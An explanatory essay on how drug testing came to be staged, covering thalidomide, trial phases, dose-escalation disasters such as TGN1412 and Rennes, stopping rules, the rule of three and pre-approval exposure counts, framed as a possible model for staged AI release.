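# Phased clinical trials and post-marketing surveillance as a model of staged exposure

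## How drug testing came to be staged, and what thalidomide changed

Most countries forbid the sale of a new drug until its maker has tested it in people through a series of clinical trials, each usually larger than the last. They keep collecting reports of harm for as long as doctors prescribe the drug. This is a form of staged exposure, in which more people receive a risky product only after someone has examined the results from a smaller group. Exposure means how many people have received the drug, and for how long. Some proposals for regulating artificial intelligence (AI) are modeled on drug testing, because AI developers also tend to release a new system to a few users before they release it to everyone.

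The sponsor is the company or other body that runs a drug's trials and applies for its approval. It recruits doctors, known as investigators, to give the drug and record what happens. An ethics committee reviews each trial's plan, including the risks to participants and what the investigators will tell them. A regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decides whether trials may start and, later, whether the sponsor may sell the drug. If the drug is approved, prescribers then decide whether to give it to patients who were not in any trial.

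The sponsor first tests the drug in animals to learn which doses are poisonous and which organs it damages. In Phase I, researchers give it to a few dozen volunteers, often healthy ones, to learn what dose people can tolerate. Phase II tests it in perhaps a few hundred patients with the disease, for a first sign that it works. Phase III usually compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. If the regulator judges that the benefits outweigh the risks, it approves the drug and sales begin. Phase IV covers studies carried out after approval, when millions of people may be taking the drug.

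People fall ill at every stage, and it is hard to tell which illnesses the drug caused. An adverse event is any harm that follows use of a drug, whatever the cause, including a leg broken in a car crash. An adverse reaction is an adverse event that the drug caused. To tell them apart, researchers need the background rate, which is how often the same harm occurs in similar people who do not take the drug. They also have to account for latency, the time between exposure and the appearance of harm, because a six-week trial will miss damage that takes a year to show.

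### Sulfanilamide and the law of 1938

None of these safeguards existed in 1937, when a Tennessee company dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in diethylene glycol, a toxic relative of antifreeze, and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* recounts that American law did not then require toxicity tests before sale, and the company had done none. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports that the elixir killed 71 adults and 34 children. Nearly all of the FDA's 239 field inspectors and chemists searched for the bottles. They recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons, and those six gallons caused the deaths.

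A bill to replace the old drug law had sat in Congress for five years. The deaths led Congress to pass it, according to the FDA's history of the statute, and President Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938. From then on, a manufacturer had to present evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

The Act contained few rules on how companies gathered that evidence. They could send an unapproved drug to doctors for testing, but the law did not set out in detail who would oversee the tests, as the FDA historian John Swann explains in Smithsonian Magazine's *The Woman Who Stood Between America and a Generation of 'Thalidomide Babies'*. In a memoir that the FDA published, Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who later joined the agency, described a test that went wrong. Not long before 1952, the dean of the University of South Dakota's medical school set up a study comparing two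 morphine-like compounds in volunteers, who were university employees and their relatives. The dean was in hospital with gout on the day, so a young assistant ran the study. The assistant was still giving the injections when the first volunteer lost consciousness, then a second, then a third. Two of them died, and a pause after the first injection might well have saved one.

### Thalidomide in Europe

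The West German company Chemie Grünenthal put the sedative thalidomide on the market in 1957, and within a few years firms were selling it in 46 countries (Vargesson, 2015, *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*). They advertised it as completely safe and gave doctors free packets to hand to women with morning sickness. By 1960, West Germans were taking a million doses a day, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*.

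The early evidence on thalidomide was thin. *The History of Thalidomide* describes an early German clinical report on 300 patients that had no placebo group and did not state how long anyone took the drug. Animals could swallow huge doses without ill effect, but they absorbed the drug poorly, so these tests were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed.

Doctors noticed thalidomide's nerve damage first. On 31 December 1960 the British Medical Journal printed a letter from a doctor, Leslie Florence, about patients who had developed peripheral neuritis, a painful tingling of the hands and feet, after taking the drug for a long time. The birth defects were harder to trace. Thalidomide does its characteristic damage between about day 20 and day 36 after fertilisation, when many women do not yet know that they are pregnant. The damage became apparent at birth, nearly eight months later, and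 the mother might have felt nothing worse than drowsiness from the drug.

Doctors detected the harm from thalidomide because the injury was normally so rare that they noticed the increase. Many of the children had phocomelia, in which the long bones of a limb are short or missing and the hand or foot sits close to the trunk. The German scientist Wiedemann published the first warning of the increase in September 1961, according to *Teratology*, though the increase alone did not identify a cause.

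Widukind Lenz, a Hamburg paediatrician, questioned the families. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that about a fifth of the mothers who answered a first questionnaire said they had taken thalidomide, and that the share rose to half when Lenz asked about the drug specifically. People forget taking a sleeping pill, and Scientific American's podcast episode *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide* describes one mother who at first had no memory of it, then recalled that her whole family had taken a sedative after her father's funeral, when she was a month pregnant. The episode also recounts how Lenz telephoned Grünenthal on 15 November 1961 and asked it to withdraw the drug. The company resisted and raised the prospect of legal action. On 26 November a Sunday newspaper ran the story, and within hours Grünenthal announced the withdrawal.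 William McBride, an obstetrician in Australia, had independently reached the same conclusion and told the drug's British supplier.

Lenz admitted at the time that the case against thalidomide was not conclusively proven. Helen Taussig, an American heart specialist, spent six weeks investigating in Europe early in 1962 and found something close to a control group. American army hospitals in Germany did not use the drug, and the children of American servicemen there appeared unaffected.

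Vargesson puts the toll at more than 10,000 children with severe malformations. Among the worst affected, as many as 40% died in infancy. Miscarriages and stillbirths would add to the figure, but nobody counted them or knows how many women took the drug.

### Kelsey and the sixty-day clock

The American company Richardson-Merrell applied to the FDA in September 1960 to sell thalidomide under the name Kevadon. Kelsey had started at the agency a month earlier, and her supervisors gave her the application because they thought a sleeping pill would be easy to review.

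At the time, a new drug was approved automatically unless the FDA objected within sixty days. Kelsey and two colleagues, a chemist and a pharmacologist, each found gaps in the application, so the agency declared it incomplete, and did so again when Merrell resubmitted it. Kelsey objected that most of the clinical reports read like testimonials. Early in 1961, she came across Florence's letter and wondered what up to nine months of exposure might do to a fetus if a few months could injure an adult's nerves. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy and declined to do further studies, though it offered to put a warning on the label.

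On 30 November 1961 Merrell telephoned the FDA with the news about thalidomide from Germany. Kelsey says in her FDA memoir that she was very surprised. Her objections had been theoretical. Nobody had shown that the drug was safe in pregnancy, and the sponsor had the burden of showing it. Merrell withdrew the application on 8 March 1962. The 1938 law had worked, but only because Kelsey kept writing letters before the review deadline passed. Taussig thought that American regulators could easily have let the drug through.

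### A trial in name only

Thalidomide still reached American homes. While the FDA was holding up approval, Merrell was sending tablets to doctors "for investigational use", which the law allowed.

Counts of the doctors vary slightly. Time's *The Thalidomide Disaster*, written as the story broke, gave 1,231, where earlier estimates had been about 100. A book by Sunday Times journalists, which HuffPost's *When Mad Men Met a Sedative* draws on, gave 1,267 doctors, 2,528,412 tablets and some 20,000 patients. Scientific American's *Sixty Years Later, and Thalidomide Is Still With Us* cites a government count of August 1962 that found over 15,000 recipients, about one in five of them women of childbearing age. The New York Times' *The Story of Thalidomide in the U.S., Told Through Documents* (2020), based on FDA files, also gives a figure of up to 20,000 people, but across two trials, Merrell's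 and a smaller one by Smith, Kline & French. There is thus an exact count of the tablets but only approximate figures for the people who received them. Tantibanchachai's figure for pregnant women is "at least 207".

Merrell had named only thirty or forty investigators in its application, but its salesmen told other doctors that approval was close and that they need not bother much about records. Ray Nulsen, a Cincinnati obstetrician, was the named author of a published trial of thalidomide in late pregnancy. He later testified that Merrell's director of clinical research had written the paper. Nulsen said he had passed on his results by telephone, or perhaps over lunch or golf. In October 1961 one of Nulsen's patients took a single dose in the first weeks of pregnancy, and her daughter was born with phocomelia in both arms.

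The missing records mattered most once the danger was known. Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* reports that Merrell sent its first American warning, in December 1961, to the 37 doctors listed in its application. The FDA believed no other doctors had the drug. It did not ask for a full list until April 1962, after Kelsey had visited Taussig and seen photographs of the children. That summer its inspectors set out to interview every doctor. Some were on holiday, others refused to talk, and many of the patients did not know the drug was experimental. In one case in the files, a doctor prescribed thalidomide to a man, who gave it to his pregnant daughter.

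Bad information about exposure also misled the scientists. H. Weicker, who was investigating the German cases, wrote to American hospitals to ask whether they had seen similar births. Only Cincinnati, Merrell's home city, had. But the German manufacturer had wrongly led Weicker to believe that thalidomide was on general sale in the United States, in which case the drug should have caused birth defects across the country. He therefore took the Cincinnati cluster as evidence that thalidomide was not the cause, although it actually implicated the drug.

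The FDA eventually identified 17 affected births in the United States. Tantibanchachai attributes all of them to the trial, but Kelsey, who was at the agency during the inquiry, recalled that in about half of the cases the family had obtained the drug abroad. Kelsey's count of births from American supplies varies between eight and ten. All of these numbers are probably too low, because the New York Times found that investigators dropped cases that would not help a prosecution, including that of the woman whose father gave her the tablets. The Justice Department declined to bring charges in September 1964. Its letter said Kevadon had harmed one baby, and someone wrote "Not correct" in the margin.

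When a trial enrolls participants, the sponsor has a list of their names and can warn them, follow them long enough for late harms to appear, and calculate the rate of injury. For thalidomide, Merrell had a mailing list of doctors rather than patients, and it did not give the regulator most of that list until asked.

### Rules before sale, reports after it

Senator Estes Kefauver had been trying for years to pass a drug bill. In July 1962, people close to him took the Kelsey story to the Washington Post, and the public reaction led Congress to pass the bill without a dissenting vote. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments required manufacturers to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. They also required the FDA to approve each new drug explicitly, where previously a drug could be approved simply because the agency had not objected.

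Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so requiring proof of efficacy would not have stopped it. The changes that addressed the Merrell affair concerned testing, and the FDA set out much of the detail in regulations in 1963. Before giving a new drug to anyone, a sponsor now had to send the agency details of the drug's chemistry, the results of animal tests and a plan naming the investigators and the kind of people they would enrol. The sponsor also had to report progress at least once a year and alarming side effects immediately. Investigators had to keep records of the drug they received and of who took it. The regulations also set out the division into Phases I, II and III. Senator Jacob Javits had patient consent added to the law itself at a late stage.

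Critics said the new requirements slowed innovation and raised prices. Tantibanchachai reports that approvals of new single drugs fell from an average of 46.2 a year before the amendments to 15.7 in the decade after. These counts don't show how much of the drop came from losing good drugs and how much from keeping out useless ones.

Britain's best-known response dealt with drugs already on sale. Lenz and McBride had worked out the cause largely on their own, with no national office collecting such suspicions. *Seeing yellow* (Killgore, 2015) recounts that Sir Derrick Dunlop, who chaired the new Committee on Safety of Drugs, asked Bill Inman, a young physician from industry, to design an early-warning procedure. Under the resulting Yellow Card scheme of 1964, a doctor who suspected that a drug had harmed a patient could report it on a yellow card without having to prove it. Patients can now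 report too, on the card or online. The committee also issued warnings. In *Happy 50th birthday, Yellow Cards*, Aronson (2014) recalls that the first handout in a medical school pharmacology course was a leaflet from the committee warning that the antibiotic chloramphenicol could cause a blood disorder.

Regulators call such an unsolicited report of a suspected reaction a spontaneous report. Pharmacovigilance is the wider work of detecting, assessing and preventing drug harms, mainly after approval. In 1968 the World Health Organization (WHO) began a programme to pool reports from national schemes to help detect reactions too rare to stand out in one country.

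## How each trial phase enlarges exposure

Before testing a new drug in people, an American sponsor sends the FDA an investigational new drug application, or IND. If the FDA raises no objection within thirty days, the trial may begin. The FDA's silence now only allows a trial to start, whereas it allowed sales when Kelsey was reviewing thalidomide. The rules are in part 312 of the federal drug regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*.

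The FDA objects to a trial by issuing a clinical hold, which delays the trial or suspends it if it is already running. The agency can do this if volunteers face an unreasonable and significant risk, if the investigators lack the right training, or if the sponsor has sent too little information to judge the danger. It can also halt a Phase II or III trial whose design is clearly too weak to answer its question. An official can impose the hold by telephone and has up to thirty days to explain it in writing. During the hold, nobody new may start the drug, and people already taking it should stop unless the FDA decides it is safer for them to continue. The sponsor may restart only when the agency agrees. If the danger is immediate and substantial, the FDA can terminate the IND, and the sponsor must then end every trial under it and recall the unused drug.

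A hold depends on the FDA learning of a problem. Sponsors have seven days to report an unexpected reaction that is fatal or life-threatening, and fifteen days to report other serious and unexpected reactions. They have to report an adverse event only if there is some evidence that the drug caused it. A single case can be enough if drugs are a well-known cause of the event, as with liver injury, or if few people experience it, as with a torn tendon. But if the event is common among the trial's patients even without the drug, the sponsor has to show that it happens more often in the group taking the drug. The FDA is therefore likely to learn last about harms that look like ordinary illness.

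The FDA issues no separate permit for Phase II or Phase III. One investigational new drug application (IND) can cover all three phases, the phases may overlap, and the agency's comments are advice unless it also imposes a clinical hold. The sponsor decides whether to move to the next phase, but either the FDA or the ethics committee can refuse to allow it.

### Phase I: finding a dose

Phase I generally involves 20 to 80 people. Investigators study how the body absorbs and clears the drug, how the drug affects the body, and which side effects appear as the dose rises. They take repeated blood samples and monitor the volunteers closely, often during overnight stays in a clinic. Many cancer drugs are too toxic to give to healthy people, so Phase I trials of those drugs enroll patients instead.

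Researchers traditionally set the starting dose by finding the largest dose that caused no visible harm in animals, converting it to a human dose by body surface area, and dividing by at least ten. One or two people take the drug first, and if they stay well, the rest of the group takes it too. The investigators and the sponsor then review the results and decide whether a new group can take a higher dose. The trial plan sets the size of each increase and the findings that would stop it.

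Cancer trials have long used a rule called "3+3". Three patients take a dose. If none has a serious toxicity, as defined in the trial plan, the next three take a higher dose. If one does, three more patients take the same dose, and the trial moves to a higher dose only if none of these three has a serious toxicity. If two or more patients at the same dose have one, escalation stops, and the investigators usually choose the next lower dose.

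The arithmetic shows how much six patients can reveal. Let p be the true chance that a patient suffers a toxicity at some dose. The chance that the first three are all unharmed is (1−p)³. The chance that exactly one of the first three is harmed is 3p(1−p)², and the chance that the next three then escape is (1−p)³. So the chance of moving up is

(1−p)³ + 3p(1−p)⁵.

If the dose harms one patient in ten, the trial moves to a higher dose about 91% of the time. If it harms three in ten, which most oncologists would consider close to the limit, the trial still does so 49% of the time. If it harms one in two, the figure is 17%. The rule stops very toxic doses fairly reliably, but it lets less toxic ones through about half the time or more. It also counts only harm that appears within a set period, often the first three or four weeks of treatment, so later harm does not affect the decision. Statisticians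 have developed alternatives that use more of the information by fitting a curve to the results at every dose so far, but the 3+3 rule needs no software and doctors can apply it at the bedside.

### London, 2006

On 13 March 2006, six healthy men received an antibody called TGN1412 at a commercial research unit inside Northwick Park Hospital in London, and two others received a placebo. The German company TeGenero had designed the drug to activate T cells, a type of immune cell, and hoped it would treat leukaemia and rheumatoid arthritis.

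The starting dose looked cautious. Monkeys had tolerated 50 mg per kilogram of body weight, which converts by body surface area to about 16 mg per kilogram in a human. Dividing by ten gives 1.6 mg per kilogram, but TeGenero started at 0.1, one five-hundredth of the monkeys' dose. Staff infused the men one after another, about ten minutes apart.

Within about ninety minutes of their infusions, all six were ill with headaches, vomiting and falling blood pressure. Their T cells had set off a cytokine storm, a flood of the signalling proteins that drive inflammation. Within a day they were in intensive care with failing lungs and kidneys. All six survived, though one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

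Researchers later found that the drug had not harmed the monkeys because their T cells lack its target, which is present on the human T cells that caused most of the damage. No safety factor derived from the monkeys could have accounted for that difference. But a longer gap between the men's infusions could have limited the injuries. If the staff had waited two hours after the first infusion, one man would have needed intensive care instead of six. The South Dakota study that Kelsey described had gone wrong in the same way half a century earlier.

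A British expert group recommended two changes, and European regulators adopted both in a 2007 guideline. For drugs of this kind, sponsors should start from the smallest dose expected to have any biological effect in humans, called the minimum anticipated biological effect level (MABEL). They should also wait long enough after dosing the first person to see a reaction before dosing the next. In *FIH dose selection beyond MABEL*, Matsumoto credits the approach with making trials safer, but warns that very low starting doses can prolong the escalation and give early participants too little drug to help them, which matters more when the participants are patients. In June 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on calculating the MABEL with computer models of human biology, as part of a move away from basing first doses on animal toxicity.

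### Rennes, 2016

The second disaster came from a drug that had already passed most of Phase I. The Portuguese company Bial hoped to treat pain with BIA 10-2474, which was designed to block an enzyme that breaks down some of the body's own cannabis-like substances. A French contractor, Biotrial, ran the trial in Rennes. More than eighty volunteers had taken the drug, in single doses of up to 100 mg or in daily doses of up to 20 mg, without a serious reaction.

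In January 2016 six volunteers began taking 50 mg by mouth once a day, while two others took a placebo. On the evening of the fifth day one of the six fell ill and went to hospital. The next morning, before anyone knew what was wrong, staff gave the other five their sixth dose. The man in hospital died a week after he was admitted. Scans showed brain damage in others, and at least two of them had lasting trouble with memory or balance.

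Dosing one person a day before the others would not have helped here, because the harm took five days of repeated doses to appear. An expert committee appointed by the French medicines agency estimated that about 5 mg was enough to block the enzyme completely, so a tenfold increase was unlikely to add benefit. It also thought the jump from 20 to 50 mg was too large. The most likely explanation for the injuries is that the drug acted on other targets in the brain at high doses.

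European regulators revised their guideline in 2017. Sponsors now have to justify the highest dose they plan to give as well as the first, and to consider staggering repeated doses as well as single ones. They also have to specify in advance which findings will stop the dosing, and review each group's results before the next group starts. The sixth dose in Rennes is the clearest case for these rules. The investigators had eight people under constant observation and enough information to pause, but they weren't required to review it before giving that dose.

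### Phase II: a first look at benefit

Phase II moves to patients with the disease, usually no more than several hundred. The investigators want to know whether the drug works, which dose works best, and which side effects are common in the short term. They often measure something that changes quickly, such as the size of a tumour or the level of a substance in the blood, because waiting to see who lives longer would take years.

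Entry criteria determine who can join a trial. A trial might accept adults with a certain stage of the disease and exclude people who have kidney disease or take other medicines. Narrow criteria make an effect easier to see and keep frail people away from a drug about which little is known, but the results then describe only patients like those admitted.

At the end of Phase II, the sponsor can ask for a meeting with the FDA. At least a month beforehand, the sponsor sends summaries of the first two phases and its plans for Phase III. According to the eCFR, the purpose of the meeting is to determine whether it is safe to proceed and whether the planned trials could support approval. The minutes record any agreements, and a sponsor that keeps to them can generally presume that its trial design is acceptable. A company about to spend tens of millions of dollars has good reason to want that assurance.

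A drug is more likely to fail in Phase II than at any other step. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade association, counted how often drug programs moved forward between 2011 and 2020. About 52% went from Phase I to Phase II, 29% from Phase II to Phase III, and 58% from Phase III to an application for approval. Regulators approved 91% of the applications. Multiplying these rates gives a drug entering Phase I about an 8% chance of reaching the market. Companies also drop drugs for commercial reasons, so not every failure means that a drug was unsafe or ineffective. Most failed drugs are never given to more than a few hundred people.

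### Phase III: comparison on a larger scale

Phase III usually includes several hundred to several thousand patients. The sponsor already has some evidence that the drug works, and the trial has to show whether the benefit is real and outweighs the harm. Doctors will also rely on the results when they decide how to prescribe the drug.

Patients get better or worse for many reasons besides the drug, so investigators need a control group, which may receive a placebo, an existing treatment, a different dose or nothing. They assign patients to the groups at random, so that any differences between the groups at the start are due to chance. Where possible, neither the patients nor their doctors know which treatment each patient is receiving. In its draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the FDA treats better results than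 a randomised control group as generally strong evidence. It is more cautious about trials that aim only to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one, because if the old drug happened not to work in that trial, a new drug that didn't work either would look just as good.

Randomisation keeps a comparison fair only if the analysis continues to count patients who stop treatment. In *Statistical Considerations for Premarketing Risk Assessment*, Levin and Soukup (2024), statisticians at the FDA, give an example from three trials that compared roxadustat, a pill for anaemia, with the standard injections. Each group had 1,940 patients. Adding up the deaths that occurred while patients were still on treatment gives 207 with roxadustat and 232 with the injections, which makes the pill look slightly safer. But patients who stop a drug are often the sickest, and more may stop in one group than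 in the other. Counting every death up to the end of the trials gives 413 with roxadustat and 369 with the injections. The death rate was about 17% higher with the pill when patients were compared only with others in the same trial.

Investigators who don't know which patients are taking the drug cannot properly watch for harm during a trial. Large trials therefore often have an independent data monitoring committee, made up of a few doctors and a statistician with no stake in the result. The committee reviews the outcomes for each group at set intervals, keeps them secret, and advises the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial.

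Checking the results before a trial ends raises the risk of a false alarm. Researchers usually call a result significant if a useless drug would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. If the committee applies that test halfway through and again at the end, the chance that a useless drug passes at least once rises to about 8%. With five evenly spaced checks, it is about 14%. A stopping boundary corrects for this by requiring much stronger evidence early on. Under a common version with two checks, named after the statisticians O'Brien and Fleming, the p-value must be below about 0.005 halfway through or about 0.048 at the end.

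Suppose a trial plans to enrol 2,000 patients, and halfway through, outcomes are known for 500 in each group. Sixty have died on placebo and forty on the drug. The p-value is about 0.035, which would be significant if the trial had ended there, but it misses the boundary for stopping early, so the committee lets the trial continue. With sixty deaths on placebo, the trial would stop early only if 34 or fewer patients had died on the drug. If the drug does work, this caution harms the patients on placebo. Committees commonly ask for less proof before stopping a trial for harm, since few people would want to continue until the evidence of extra deaths was beyond dispute.

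If the trial runs to completion with good results, the sponsor applies for approval. By then, a few thousand people will have taken the drug, too few to reveal most rare reactions.

### Merging the steps

The boundaries between the phases have been loosening for years. A seamless trial combines two phases under one plan, for example by testing several doses against a placebo, dropping the weaker ones, and continuing with the best. The first human trial of the cancer drug pembrolizumab started as a small dose-escalation study in 2011. The investigators kept adding groups until it had more than a thousand patients, and in 2014 the FDA approved the drug for melanoma based on results from one of those groups. This approach saved time, which was valuable for people with a fatal cancer.

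A trial that grows this way can expose hundreds of people before anyone has reviewed the early safety results as a whole. Doctors treating one group may also be slow to hear about a reaction in another. The FDA recommends that such trials have an independent committee review safety across all the groups.

On 28 April 2026 the FDA announced "real-time" trials. Investigators normally send their data to the sponsor, which analyses it and passes it on to the FDA much later. In a real-time trial, the FDA and the sponsor agree in advance on certain signs of benefit and harm, and the FDA sees those results as the trial proceeds. The FDA began with two cancer trials, a Phase II trial by AstraZeneca in a type of lymphoma and an early trial by Amgen in lung cancer. When it made the announcement, it had received and checked data from AstraZeneca's trial, while Amgen was still choosing its final sites.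 The FDA planned to select more trials for a pilot in August.

The FDA's larger aim is what it calls continuous trials. Sponsors now usually pause between phases to analyse the results and prepare the next study. The FDA reasons that this pause could shrink or disappear if reviewers have followed the trial throughout. Jeremy Walsh, the agency's chief AI officer, told reporters that the change could save "months, if not years", according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Plans to Speed Up Drug Trials With Real-Time Data, AI* (2026).

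Quicker reporting could make trials safer. The seven-day rule covers individual deaths and near-deaths, but a gradual excess of a common illness becomes visible only when someone compares the groups, and a live feed could let them do that sooner. However, the gap between phases gives people outside the trial time to review the complete results before the sponsor recruits hundreds more patients. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Announces New Real-Time Clinical Trial Initiative to Expedite Development* reports that Walsh thought formal meetings might eventually become unnecessary, and that reviewers will see only the measures agreed with the sponsor beforehand. Those measures are unlikely to include an unexpected harm. A list for Bial's trial, for example, would probably not have included brain damage. Checking the data constantly also creates the false alarms that stopping boundaries are meant to prevent.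 RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* reports that companies and academics who commented on the pilot asked the FDA to set out its goals and how it would measure them.

The government is also trying to get drugs into people sooner. In its roadmap *Operation TrialBlazer*, the US health department complains that Australia can approve an early trial in 21 to 28 days and that China now registers more trials than the United States. American review takes thirty days, which is hardly longer, so most of the delay must come from preparing the application and setting up trial sites. In September 2026 the FDA (2026) opened a pilot in which research institutions help companies write their INDs and the agency reviews each part as it arrives. It hopes to find problems before the thirty days begin and so issue fewer holds. This seems a fairly safe way to save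 time, provided the thirty-day review stays as strict.

### One pivotal trial or two

A pivotal trial is one that the sponsor relies on to prove that its drug works. For decades the FDA generally expected two. In 1997 Congress allowed it to accept one, together with other confirming evidence, and this became the usual practice for cancer drugs. In February 2026 the agency's commissioner, Martin Makary, and its head of biological products, Vinay Prasad, announced that a single trial would be the default for all new drugs.

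Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, concede that two trials guard better against luck. A useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to work in one trial, or 250 in 10,000. Its chance of doing so twice is 0.025 × 0.025, about 6 in 10,000. But they argue that this calculation suits a world where companies test substances with little idea of what they do. Today, they say, a company usually knows what its drug does in the body, and changes in the blood or the tumour can back up the main result. They add that a second trial gives no protection if both trials use a bad comparison or measure the wrong thing, and that reviewers can check a single trial harder. They cite estimates that a pivotal trial costs between $30 million and $150 million.

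A second trial matters more when fewer of the drugs entering Phase III work. Suppose that one in ten works, and that a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 drugs, one trial each would give 90 true successes and about 22 false ones, so a fifth of the successes would be useless drugs. Two trials each would give 81 true successes and probably no false ones. If half the drugs work, under 3% of the successes from a single trial each would be false. Prasad and Makary in effect assume the second case. The record partly supports this, since 58% of drugs in Phase III go on to an application, but many drugs still fail even when their mechanism is known.

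The FDA's June draft guidance is more careful than the article. The agency generally expects either a highly persuasive trial or strong confirming evidence, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. When the disease or the drug is poorly understood, it may require a stricter significance threshold than the usual 2.5%. It also acknowledges that two trials of different designs can be more convincing than one, because the same hidden flaw is less likely to affect both. The draft is not binding, and by September both Makary and Prasad had left the posts they held when they announced the policy.

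Former senior FDA officials objected to how the agency had developed and announced the change (Al-Faruque, *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, 2026). Others doubted that it would have much effect. BioCentury's *FDA’s prosaic single-trial default standard* (2026) considers the "surge" in drug development that Makary and Prasad predicted unlikely. AJMC points out that drugs for cancer and rare diseases often already needed only one trial, so the new policy mainly affects drugs for common diseases.

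Those are the drugs that the most people will take. Both trials also used to count towards the evidence on safety, so a sponsor that runs one trial instead of two will often have given the drug to fewer people by the time it goes on sale. The FDA says it might still ask for a second trial, for example when the first is too small or too short to judge the risks. Prasad and Makary say that the agency is also collecting more data on drugs after approval, which shifts some of the search for harm to the period when anyone with a prescription can take the drug.

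## What trials of a few thousand people cannot show

A drug's trials often record no cases of a serious harm that the drug can cause. A short calculation shows how much reassurance a count of zero gives.

Suppose n people take a drug and none of them suffers a particular harm. If each person's chance of the harm is p, one person escapes with probability 1−p, and all n escape with probability (1−p)ⁿ. The higher the true risk, the less likely it is that everyone escapes. Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the risk for which this would happen only 5% of the time:

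(1−p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1−p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1−p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if nobody among 1,500 people has suffered a harm, the risk could still be as high as 1 in 500. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), because some surgeons were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. They credit it to a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley and advise using it for groups of more than 30 people. At 30, the rule gives an upper limit of 10%, compared with an exact limit of 9.5%, and the gap shrinks as the group grows.

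The rule also gives the size of trial needed to see a harm. Onakpoya explains in *Rare adverse events in clinical trials* that a trial needs 3,000 people taking the drug to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a reaction that affects 1 in 1,000. Doctors may well dismiss a single case as bad luck, and a trial needs about 6,300 people taking the drug to have a 95% chance of seeing at least three.

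The calculation assumes that one patient's reaction doesn't make another's more likely, which is reasonable for most drugs, though a contaminated batch would break the assumption. It also assumes that everyone faces the same risk, both in the trial and after approval, that the investigators recognise the harm, and that the harm hardly ever happens without the drug. Even if all this holds, there may have been cases that the published report doesn't mention. Onakpoya notes that trial reports sometimes leave out events that affected fewer than 2% of participants, or even 5%, although the investigators recorded them.

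People can also misuse the upper limit by treating it as an estimate. Suppose an old drug causes a serious reaction in 1% of patients, and a new one has caused none in its first 100. A doctor who compares the old drug's 1% with the new drug's upper limit of 3% will choose the old one, even if everything known about the two suggests the new one is safer. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that this kind of caution can lead to worse decisions later. It recommends a Bayesian estimate, which combines the trial results with what researchers already knew, for example from similar drugs.

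### How many people take a drug before approval

In 1994 regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States, working through the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), agreed on how much exposure they expected before approval. Their guideline, E1, covers drugs for long-term treatment of conditions that are not life-threatening. The European Medicines Agency published it as *Note for Guidance on Population Exposure* (1995). The FDA published the same text as *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), stating that the guideline did not bind the agency.

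The ICH expected about 1,500 people to take the drug in all, some only briefly. Between 300 and 600 should take it for six months, and 100 for a year. Trials of this size should give a good measure of harms that affect about 1 in 100 people within three months, but the ICH did not expect them to characterise harms rarer than 1 in 1,000.

The last of these numbers comes from the rule of three. Under the guideline, if none of 100 patients has a serious reaction in a year, there is reasonable assurance that the true risk is no more than 3%. A 3% risk would still mean 30,000 serious reactions for every million people who took the drug for a year. The ICH accepted such a small group because the available information suggested that most reactions begin in the first few months, though it acknowledged that this information was incomplete.

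The guideline has exceptions. Sponsors may need more patients, or longer trials, if animal tests or related drugs point to a late harm, if the drug's benefit is small, or if the drug might add to an already common illness. They may need fewer patients if the disease is rare. Japan accepted as few as 500 people because it required surveillance after approval.

Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues (2013), in *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines*, counted how many people had taken each of 200 new drugs before the European Union approved it between 2000 and 2010. The median was 1,708 for standard drugs and 438 for orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases. These counts included healthy volunteers and anyone who had taken even one dose. A British count from the late 1980s had found a median of 1,480, so the numbers had grown only a little in two decades.

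Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, repeated the analysis for 498 drugs that the EU approved from 2011 to 2023. The medians were similar, at 1,787 people for standard drugs and 333 for orphan drugs. But the overall median fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017 onwards. Bouwman and colleagues attribute this to more drugs for rare diseases and narrowly defined patient groups, and to faster approval routes. Vaccines had the largest trials, with a median of 9,772 people.

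They also report that 46% of standard drugs for chronic diseases fell short of the guideline's recommendations for six-month use, up from about 20% in the earlier period. Most of this rise comes from missing data. The EU's public reports gave no usable six-month figure for 57 of the 154 drugs, and those drugs are included in the 46%. The earlier study lacked the figure for only 6 of 84. Among drugs with a figure, roughly 85% met the recommendations in the later period and 88% in the earlier one.

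### Rare harms

Suppose a drug harms 1 in 10,000 of the people who take it. If 1,708 people take it before approval, the chance that at least one of them is harmed is 1 − 0.9999¹⁷⁰⁸, or about 16%. If 10 million people take it afterwards, about 1,000 of them will be harmed.

The table gives the chance of at least one case for programs of different sizes, using the medians from the two European counts and a hypothetical program of 30,000.

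| People who took the drug before approval | Harm of 1 in 100 | Harm of 1 in 1,000 | Harm of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 438 (orphan drugs, 2000–2010) | 99% | 35% | 4% |
| 1,708 (standard drugs, 2000–2010) | over 99% | 82% | 16% |
| 9,772 (vaccines, 2011–2023) | over 99% | over 99% | 62% |
| 30,000 | over 99% | over 99% | 95% |

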